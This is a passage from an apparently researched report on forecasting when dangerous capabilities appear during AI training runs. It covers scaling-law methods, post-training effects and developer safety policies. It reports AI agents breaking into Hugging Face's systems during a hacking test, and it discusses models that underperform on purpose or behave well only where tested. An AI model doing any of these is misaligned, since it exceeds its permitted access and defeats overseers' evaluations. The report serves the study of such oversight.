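Here $B$ is the score at chance and $A$ is the slope after the onset. The constants $k$, $a$ and $c$ describe how the onset moves. The researchers fit all five constants together. They can't then set $n$ to zero, because zero has no logarithm, so they set it to the number of worked examples in the ordinary prompt, usually about five.

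With invented constants $k = 0.004$, $a = 2$ and $c = 1.81$, the onset comes at a loss of 2.00 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 1.92 with 200 and 1.82 with five. A run whose latest checkpoint has a loss of 1.90 would show the ability after fine-tuning on 200 or 1,000 examples, but not without fine-tuning. The developer could measure the first two onsets and infer the third.

The test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models trained on 1 trillion tokens. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned six to nine checkpoints from the 3-billion-parameter model's training run. They treated all of these checkpoints as before the onset, although three turned out to be just past it on GSM8K, with accuracies below 3 per cent. They then used checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the actual onset. The table gives onsets as losses, so a predicted value above the actual one means the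 prediction was too early. CoLA tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. The numbers of fine-tuning runs are calculated from the checkpoints and data amounts listed for each task, and exclude the trials used to choose settings.

| Test | Predicted onset | Actual onset | 90 per cent range of prediction | Reach, in compute | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times | 78 |
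| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times | 104 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times | 189 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times | 153 |

All four predictions came within 0.1 nats of the actual onset, which the researchers had set as the standard for success. That standard is loose for a warning. In the invented run used earlier, the loss reaches 2.10 at 260 billion tokens and takes until 1 trillion to fall another 0.1. The actual miss on MMLU, 0.041, would be the difference between 260 and about 420 billion tokens in that run. The stated ranges are also too narrow, since they contain the actual onset for only two of the four tests. Three predictions were too early, which is the safer direction, but the one for CoLA was too late.

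The reach is the ratio of the compute of the first model past the onset to that of the best model in the fit. Within one run, compute grows in proportion to tokens. If the same ratios held there, the developer of a 45-day run that acquires the ability on its last day could make the prediction on about day 10 for a test like MMLU and on about day 24 for one like CommonsenseQA.

The method suits a single run because it needs several models at different losses, and the run's own checkpoints provide them. Snell and colleagues justify using checkpoints by citing the finding that models with equal pretraining loss perform alike, even after fine-tuning. They checked this across the three OpenLLaMA sizes, but not for other architectures. The developer can convert the loss at the onset into a date only with a forecast of the run's loss.

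The error depends heavily on the number of checkpoints and their spacing. Leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. With only three of the last six checkpoints, that error was 0.037 or 1.663 nats, depending on which three the researchers kept. On MMLU, leaving out the last four checkpoints gave an error of 2.3 nats, which is larger than the loss at which the ability appears. In a real run, the developer could not see such an error until the ability appeared or failed to appear when predicted.

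The fine-tuning takes little computing power compared with pretraining, since the most informative runs often use only a few hundred examples. But the developer needs good training data for the dangerous task and has to deliberately train dozens of copies of the model to be better at it. Securing both the data and the copies could cost more than the computing. Fine-tuning may also work less well for a task such as breaking into a network. Snell and colleagues warn that it may be less effective when a model has to combine many skills.

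They made one forecast closer to such a task. The three LLaMA 2 models they tested solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The fitted law predicted onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody could check the forecast.

### Fitting the score without the likelihood

Once a score has risen clearly above chance, likelihood may no longer help much. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute $C$. With accuracy $Q$ rescaled so that chance is zero, their formula is

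$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This formula has the same form as the ten-token arithmetic. If the loss per answer token falls as a power of compute, then $-\ln P = m\ell$ does too. The researchers chose the formula because it fitted their data and don't explain why it works, so the match may be partly coincidental.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, fitted the formula to the models trained with less compute, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 1.5 percentage points. Predicting answer likelihood first and then converting it into accuracy gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the conversion. Although the logistic conversion fitted the training data well, the researchers attribute the two-step method's lower accuracy to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

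In the same experiments, Krajewski and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the correct answer was very closely related to average accuracy across their models ($R^2$ above 0.95), although Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the effect of the wrong options does not cancel out in an average. Both can be right, because the wrong options may shift average accuracy by a regular amount when every model uses the same training recipe, while leaving accuracy on single questions unpredictable.

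For early warning, the direct method has an obvious gap. The researchers left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy, so the formula can't start from a test that all models fail. They also used only finished models. Their formula for varying amounts of data suggests a single-run version,

$$-\ln Q(D) = \frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

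with the size $N_0$ fixed, but they did not test it on checkpoints. For a score that has already started to rise, the network that Hu and colleagues trained to extrapolate a run's past scores is closer to the developer's problem.

### Giving the model part of the answer

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps the pass-fail score but makes the test easier. The model is given part of a correct solution and completes the rest. In the ten-token example with $p = 0.5$, revealing the first six tokens raises the pass rate from 0.001 to $0.5^4$, or about 0.06. A developer can measure the higher rate with a few hundred attempts.

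The researchers vary the hint level $H$ from nothing to the whole solution, either by showing its opening or by hiding a random selection of its words. They fit one law to all the hint levels and model sizes together:

$$S(C, H) = \max\bigl(F,\ S_0 + (S_1 - S_0)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of compute or model size, $F$ is the floor at which failing models score, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. More help acts like more compute, so we can use the scores of small models with hints to predict where the curve will rise for large models without hints. Setting $H = 0$ gives the forecast for the original test.

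On GSM8K, the models in one family scored near zero until they had used $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. Models with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 per cent when shown half the words of the solution. In a variant of the method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. This variant used results from models with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the score of a model with $10^{23}$. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary fit to the same smaller models' unaided scores was 13 points too low. Across all families and tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

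Variation between runs still makes the forecasts less accurate. The variant with a stronger model had an average error of 3.3 points with several seeds at most of the smaller budgets, and 10.2 points with one seed per budget. The study compared separate models, so a developer who used checkpoints from one run, with training tokens in place of model size, would be relying on an untested version of the method.

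The same study found that answer likelihood ranked models poorly when they almost always failed the task. The researchers took seven models that almost always failed AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven that almost always failed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They established the true order of each group from thousands of attempts per problem on AIME and about a thousand on Humanity's Last Exam, then compared it with a ranking by the likelihood of the reference solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the likelihood ranking scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. Rankings based on hinted attempts did better on both.

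This was a hard test because the accuracies within each group differed by at most 1.3 percentage points and the models came from different families. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models may not even have one true order, because ranking them by whether they succeed at least once in 50 attempts barely agreed with ranking them by average accuracy. Likelihood may well do better at comparing two checkpoints of one run. Still, a long reference solution can become more probable for many reasons, and these results are a reason not to assume that the model with the higher likelihood is nearer to passing.

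Hints might also work where answer likelihood is hard to define. In a simulated break-in, the developer could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model continue by any route. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this extension but have not tried it on a safety test. They estimate that one attempt at a network-attack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Ten attempts at each of eleven hint levels would cost $330,000 to $550,000 per checkpoint, or somewhat less if attempts that start partway through are shorter.

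### Tasks with and without an early rise

The case for an early rise is strongest for short written answers with essentially one correct wording. On GSM8K and similar tests of calculation and programming, bits per byte improve measurably among models whose exact-match scores are close to zero. A hazardous-knowledge test that asks for the name of a reagent or a gene would probably behave the same way, as long as the developer checks that the decisive tokens improve along with the easy ones.

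On multiple-choice tests, whether answer likelihood rises early depends on the format. If the model has to give a letter, the likelihood of the correct letter tends to stay at the guessing level until accuracy moves, so an alarm based on it has little or no lead time. If the developer scores the text of the options, the likelihood of the correct option rises early, but the wrong options usually become more probable too, so false alarms are the main danger. Many existing tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice, and rewriting them as short-answer questions would make them more useful for tracking a run.

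On problems that need long reasoning, measures based on worked solutions rose smoothly along the Olmo 3 run, well before the end of training. Nobody knows how long before a pass such a rise begins, and it could partly reflect the model's growing familiarity with the style of the solutions. Answer likelihood is even harder to use for a simulated break-in, because success may depend on a few decisions among thousands of routine tokens. Hints or fine-tuned checkpoints look more promising for such tests, though nobody has yet shown that either can forecast a hazardous ability from one run's checkpoints.

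## Whether a checkpoint warning holds for the finished AI system and leaves time to act

Before releasing a pretrained model, the developer post-trains it, lets it write out long reasoning before it answers, and often connects it to tools such as a browser or a command line. The finished system may then pass tests that every pretraining checkpoint failed. A warning from a checkpoint is useful only if it still holds after these changes and comes early enough for the developer to respond.

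### One reference answer, many ways to succeed

Answer likelihood covers only one written answer, but a system that reasons at length can reach the right result in a huge number of ways. Its pass rate is the sum of all their probabilities:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid x) = \sum_{z \in Z(x)} P(z \mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the set of all attempts at problem $x$ that end correctly. Any single attempt contributes almost nothing to the sum. If a reference solution is 1,000 tokens long and the model's average loss on it is 0.2 nats per token, its probability is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, even if the model solves the problem half the time. A developer who tracks only this solution is assuming that its probability rises at about the same pace as that of the other correct solutions. Post-training can make that assumption false by making the model favour a different style of solution.

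Tools also let a system try again. Suppose one attempt to exploit a software flaw works 1 per cent of the time, and the system can see whether it worked. A hundred independent attempts would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but a checkpoint that fails a single-attempt test could still become a dangerous system.

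Some abilities have no reference answer. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of dangerous capability, and the higher is called Critical. A model can reach it in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Nobody can write down the answers to such a test beforehand. The nearest substitute is a set of recently published flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that became public between June and August 2026. The company built the test because it worried that its new model, Astra, might have seen the answers to an older one during training. A developer could measure the likelihood that each checkpoint assigns to known attacks on such flaws, although recognising a published attack is easier than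 inventing one.

Even tests of a finished model can miss what happens in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for such tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. These failures were unwanted actions rather than unexpected abilities, but short fixed answers from a half-trained model are probably an even poorer guide to what a system will do over hours of work.

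### Which problems post-training fixes

The most direct evidence on forecasting the effect of post-training comes from *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026), which used harmless mathematics problems. Duan compared 18 post-training runs, 16 published by other groups and two carried out by Duan. The runs started from two base models (models before the post-training under study), each with about 1.5 billion parameters. One had already learned to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning, and the other was a pretrained model specialised in mathematics.

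The main analysis covered problems that the base model had solved at least once, but in no more than about 10 per cent of attempts. There were 156 such problems for the reasoning model and 249 for the mathematics model. For each problem, Duan measured the rise in pass rate after post-training, called the gain.

A weak forecast could mean that the signal is poor, or that the gains are mostly random and nothing could predict them. Duan separated the two by checking how well the runs agreed with one another. Split the runs from one base model into two halves, average the gains in each half, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two averages across problems. The reliability of the average over all the runs is then

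$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and no signal should be expected to correlate with that average at more than $\sqrt{R}$. A signal with correlation $\rho$ captures a fraction $\rho^2/R$ of the variation that can be explained. The ceiling $\sqrt{R}$ was about 0.9 for both models, so different runs largely improved the same problems.

The table gives the correlation between several signals and the average gain. Duan used a larger model's correct solutions as the reference answers, so the likelihood signals cover only the 127 and 191 problems that the larger model had solved.

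| Signal | Reasoning model | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of the least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best signal or combination captured 30 per cent of the explainable variation for the reasoning model and 24 per cent for the mathematics model. Even that result came from the larger model's pass rate, which isn't a property of the base model. The average log-probability per token is the signal most similar to bits per byte, and its correlations correspond to only about 7 and 4 per cent. The total log-probability, which isn't divided by length, does better, at about 20 and 12 per cent. Dividing by length seems to discard useful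 information here, perhaps because harder problems have longer solutions.

These results are somewhat less discouraging for a developer than they look, because a warning concerns the finished model's ability, not how much post-training improved it. When Duan predicted the pass rate after post-training instead of the gain, the signals captured 54 and 58 per cent of the explainable variation. But much of that comes from the base model's existing ability, because a problem it already solves 8 per cent of the time will probably still have a higher pass rate after post-training than one it solves 1 per cent of the time. A dangerous-capability test on which every checkpoint scores zero provides no such differences to predict from, and Duan left out problems that the base model never solved.

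Other post-trained models were better predictors. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of one existing model that a different group had post-trained from the same base. (Duan calls these models checkpoints, but they are finished post-trained models, not copies saved during pretraining.) The correlation was 0.52 for the reasoning model and 0.34 for the mathematics model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined.

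Part of that advantage arose because Duan subtracted the same estimate of the base model's pass rate from both sets of gains, so any error in the estimate shifted both in the same direction. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the base model, so the existing models kept a smaller advantage.

### Post-training a copy of a checkpoint

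If another post-trained model is the best guide, a developer could make one during pretraining. The developer would copy a checkpoint, continue training the copy while the learning rate decays, put it through a short version of the planned post-training, and test it with reasoning and tools enabled. This resembles fine-tuning checkpoints on a task so that success appears earlier, but it uses the finished model's general post-training recipe. The copy can also be tested on tasks that have no reference answer, such as a simulated break-in.

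Duan's study supports the idea only indirectly. All the runs it compared started from the same base model, whereas training a copy saved 60 per cent of the way through pretraining means starting from a weaker one. The choice of base model matters. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' gains correlated at only 0.25. A checkpoint and its successor are surely more alike than those two models, but how much more alike is an open question that researchers could test on the OLMo checkpoints.

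A single trial run would also be noisy. In the reasoning model, 28 per cent of the variation in one run's gains was common to different runs, compared with 36 per cent in the mathematics model. Sampling noise accounted for another 5 and 7 per cent respectively, and the rest, well over half, was specific to the run. The quality of the recipe also mattered a lot. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the other runs, one published run from the reasoning model scored 0.77 and another 0.16, so a carelessly chosen, low-compute trial might predict almost nothing.

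Repeating the trial helps, though most of the benefit came from the second trial. For the reasoning model, the correlation with a new run's gains was 0.54 when Duan used one other run, 0.62 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.67 with seven. These figures are probably a little high because they include runs that shared a lineage.

Even brief post-training of a checkpoint could fix one common problem. The mathematics model often failed to end with an answer in the required form until post-training corrected this. Duan removed 146 of the 395 rarely solved problems from the main analysis because more than a quarter of the base model's attempts at them had no final answer. On such problems, a raw checkpoint's pass-fail score partly measures formatting, so a lightly post-trained copy would give a fairer score.

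A trial is more conclusive when the copy passes a dangerous-capability test than when it fails. A pass shows that the ability is already within reach of anyone who has the weights, but after a failure, a longer or better post-training run might still succeed.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, describes how companies test for dangerous capabilities. One common test it lists is WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge that could be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Developers can run it automatically within days. It would be an obvious test to track during a training run.

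None of the forecasts described so far was for WMDP or any other test of hazardous knowledge, so they are not evidence that a likelihood trend can predict a pass on such a test. WMDP's multiple-choice format is also a problem, because tracking the answer letters would probably give little lead time and tracking the text of the options would risk false alarms.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's test score would not show how much harm the model could do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark improvement will affect real-world capability. A model that knows the facts in a virology question may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Developers examine that ability with slower tests involving human experts or volunteers.

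The Forum nonetheless describes something close to a checkpoint alarm, which it calls "leading indicators". These are quick measurements, such as benchmark scores or the loss on scientific text, that a developer repeats during training and compares with those of earlier generations of models. If the developer sees a jump, it runs more thorough tests. If those confirm the concern, the response may include tighter security for the rest of the run. Some developers have built dashboards to track the indicators in real time, though the Forum says this is not established practice. The Forum also mentions early work on tests that give partial credit.

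This approach combines the two kinds of trend by judging readings from the new run against those from earlier models. If two runs have similar learning-rate schedules, comparing them at the same stage also removes much of the bias from unfinished decay, because both readings are too low by a similar amount. The method is best for detecting unusual runs, but a run that follows the old pattern can still pass a threshold that the earlier models stopped just short of.

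### What developers have promised

OpenAI's first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), contained the firmest promise to test during training. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled, and it specifically mentioned periodic evaluations of checkpoints. It also planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, because measures such as stronger security take time to prepare. In one example scenario, staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops developing it until safeguards are ready.

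Testing only when training compute doubles leaves long gaps late in a run. In a 90-day run with a steady rate of computing, if the last test falls on day 90, the three before it fall on about days 11, 22 and 45. An ability that appeared on day 46 could go unnoticed for more than six weeks.

The 2025 version drops that promise and sets no fixed interval. Instead, OpenAI says it will choose a suitable checkpoint for testing if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. Under this rule, a developer that doesn't expect an ability has no duty to look for it early. But forecasts now have greater consequences. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level need extra safeguards during development, just like models that have already reached it, and work on safeguards begins when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

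OpenAI was still applying this version on 1 September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is introducing safeguards earlier in development and adding more monitoring throughout. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to less on timing, since it provides that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

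*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the latest account of OpenAI's practices. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During the research stage, the company tests models in closed environments without live internet access and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (acting as intended and within set limits). The reviews are somewhat like a checkpoint rule, but the research stage contains all of training, so they don't determine how often to test a model during training.

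Other developers have made similar promises. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared three leading companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after release. Some developers set points throughout development that trigger either light or full tests. Anthropic's early policy relied on a safety margin. Its tests were meant to reveal danger well before it arrived, so that a model could safely become more capable between tests. With a wide enough margin, a developer does not need to forecast exactly when the danger will arrive.

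Under METR's template for smaller developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer publishes scores below which it is confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Before it trains a leading model further, it must argue from test results and scaling laws that the next stretch of training won't cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. It must also run a full evaluation whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last one, and at least every six months. The template binds only companies that adopt it. Within a single run, its fourfold rule would be even coarser than OpenAI's old one, requiring no evaluation between day 22 and day 90. The requirement to justify the next stretch in advance matters more, since a trend in answer likelihood could be part of the evidence.

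OpenAI has also suggested perplexity, which would be available at every checkpoint, as an industry-wide measure of progress. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company regards perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, to be used alongside other tests. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new level. Using perplexity this way is close to assuming that equal loss means equal ability, and it has the same weakness, because one hazardous skill barely affects the average.

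### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 shows how one developer reacted to worrying results from a model still in development. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert opinion and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

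On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run. Its reasons were the break-in, the Astra results and rapid progress in its research. Two weeks later, OpenAI tied the two-week pause more narrowly to the break-in and the need to secure its training systems.

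Results from an unfinished product therefore contributed at least to the wider slowdown. But the tests detected an ability Astra might already have had. None of the three announcements mentions a trend across checkpoints or a forecast of when the model would reach the threshold. To decide whether the largest run could go ahead, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. This is closer to predicting from separate models than from the run's own history.

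OpenAI also monitors what its models do during training. Automated systems check activity inside the network, the model's written reasoning and its use of tools. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. It can stop an attack in progress, but it can't give several weeks' notice that a model will become able to carry one out.

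### How much notice a developer needs

Suppose a pretraining run lasts 90 days, with a checkpoint every week. Full testing for a dangerous capability takes 14 days, and putting safeguards in place takes another 21. If the signal crosses the alarm level just after a checkpoint, nobody will see it for seven days. The developer therefore needs up to $7 + 14 + 21 = 42$ days' notice.

The only measured lead that could serve as a guide is Howe's for copying in tiny networks, which was about 15 per cent of the training up to the point when copying appeared. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern and appeared on the last day of a 90-day run, the lead would be 13.5 days, which is 28.5 days short of the 42 needed. If it appeared on day 60, the lead would be nine days. Even with the ability appearing on the last day, a run would have to last 280 days to give a 42-day lead.

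The invented durations are realistic enough. The Frontier Model Forum says the more demanding tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need more investigation. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold 25 days after its first announcement about the model. On 28 August, exactly three weeks after that announcement, it restarted the large run it had held back. Its work on security had started in July, after the break-in, so the safeguards probably took longer than three weeks.

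A developer can shorten the response in several ways.

| Response to the alarm | Longest time from signal to response, days | Within a 13.5-day lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing, then safeguards | 42 | No |
| Full testing and safeguards at the same time | 28 | No |
| The same, with daily checkpoints | 22 | No |
| Full testing, then a pause in training | 21 | No |
| Three days of automated tests, then a pause | 10 | Yes |
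| An immediate pause | 7 | Yes |

Only the options with an early pause fit in the time available. Once training stops, the ability stops developing, and the developer can take as long as it needs over the tests and safeguards. The drawback is that every false alarm also causes a pause. If the developer pauses immediately and full testing finds nothing, the machines have sat idle for 14 days, nearly a sixth of the length of the run. A developer who expects several false alarms for each real one may not accept these delays, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the lead time.

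Smoothing the readings delays the alarm. An average of the last five weekly checkpoints describes the run as it was two weeks ago, so even an immediate pause could come after 21 days instead of seven. Post-training can lengthen the warning. If it takes 30 days and the ability appears only at the end, an alarm 13.5 days before the end of pretraining gives 43.5 days' notice, just enough for the full sequence. The notice could be shorter if someone stole the weights in the meantime, because a thief could do the post-training without waiting for the developer. The developer would also need to calibrate the alarm on finished systems, which brings back the uncertainty about what post-training adds.

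### When test results decide which snapshot survives

If a developer tests many snapshots during a run, changes the training whenever one fails, and releases the first that passes, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on a single test at the end.

Suppose that a safe snapshot passes a safety test 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes by luck 5 per cent of the time. A single pass is then 18 times as likely from a safe snapshot as from a dangerous one. Now the developer tests ten snapshots and keeps one that passes. If all ten are dangerous, the chance that at least one passes is

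$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

while ten safe snapshots would almost certainly include a pass. The result is now only 2.5 times as likely if the snapshots are safe. This exaggerates the effect of luck, because neighbouring snapshots have nearly the same weights and tend to fail together. It leaves out a worse problem, though. When the developer adjusts the training after each failure, the model may learn to behave well in the tested situations and nowhere else.

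The same kind of selection is possible with dangerous-capability tests, because pass-fail scores on hard tests are so noisy that a developer who wanted a reassuring number could choose the checkpoint with the lowest score. Training against the test could also teach the model to withhold an ability it still has. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to investigate unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones, because a low score may result from a faulty test or deliberate underperformance.

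A developer can reduce this problem by holding some tests back and using them only once, at the end, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so. Alternatively, it can let independent assessors examine the whole run to see how many checkpoints it tested and what it did after each result. Earlier checkpoints may also show behaviour that the finished model has learned to hide.

OpenAI set a partial precedent for this kind of access in 2024, when it gave snapshots from different stages of training to outside experts who were testing its o1 models for risks. A full assessment would go further and could proceed in steps. The assessors would first supply a fixed set of tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints. Later, they might inspect the training data and reward signals used between two checkpoints whose scores differ sharply. They could also read a log of every change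 the developer made to the training because of a test result, which they would need in order to judge how much selection had taken place.

Developers have good reason to hesitate to give outside assessors access to training runs, because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. Running the tests on the developer's own machines and limiting what assessors can copy would protect data that is valuable only in bulk, but wouldn't stop an assessor from remembering a short technical secret. Assessors also lack established methods, and can hardly develop them without access to real runs. They could start with old runs, where a leak would do less harm. Delay is a weaker objection here than for tests just before release, because assessors can do most of the work while the model trains.

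The assessors' job would be fairly simple for an alarm based on answer likelihood. Before the run began, the developer would give them the test questions, the reference answers and the alarm level, then report the likelihood at every checkpoint. The assessors could check that nobody had changed the questions, answers or alarm level during the run, and they could count the false alarms over several runs.
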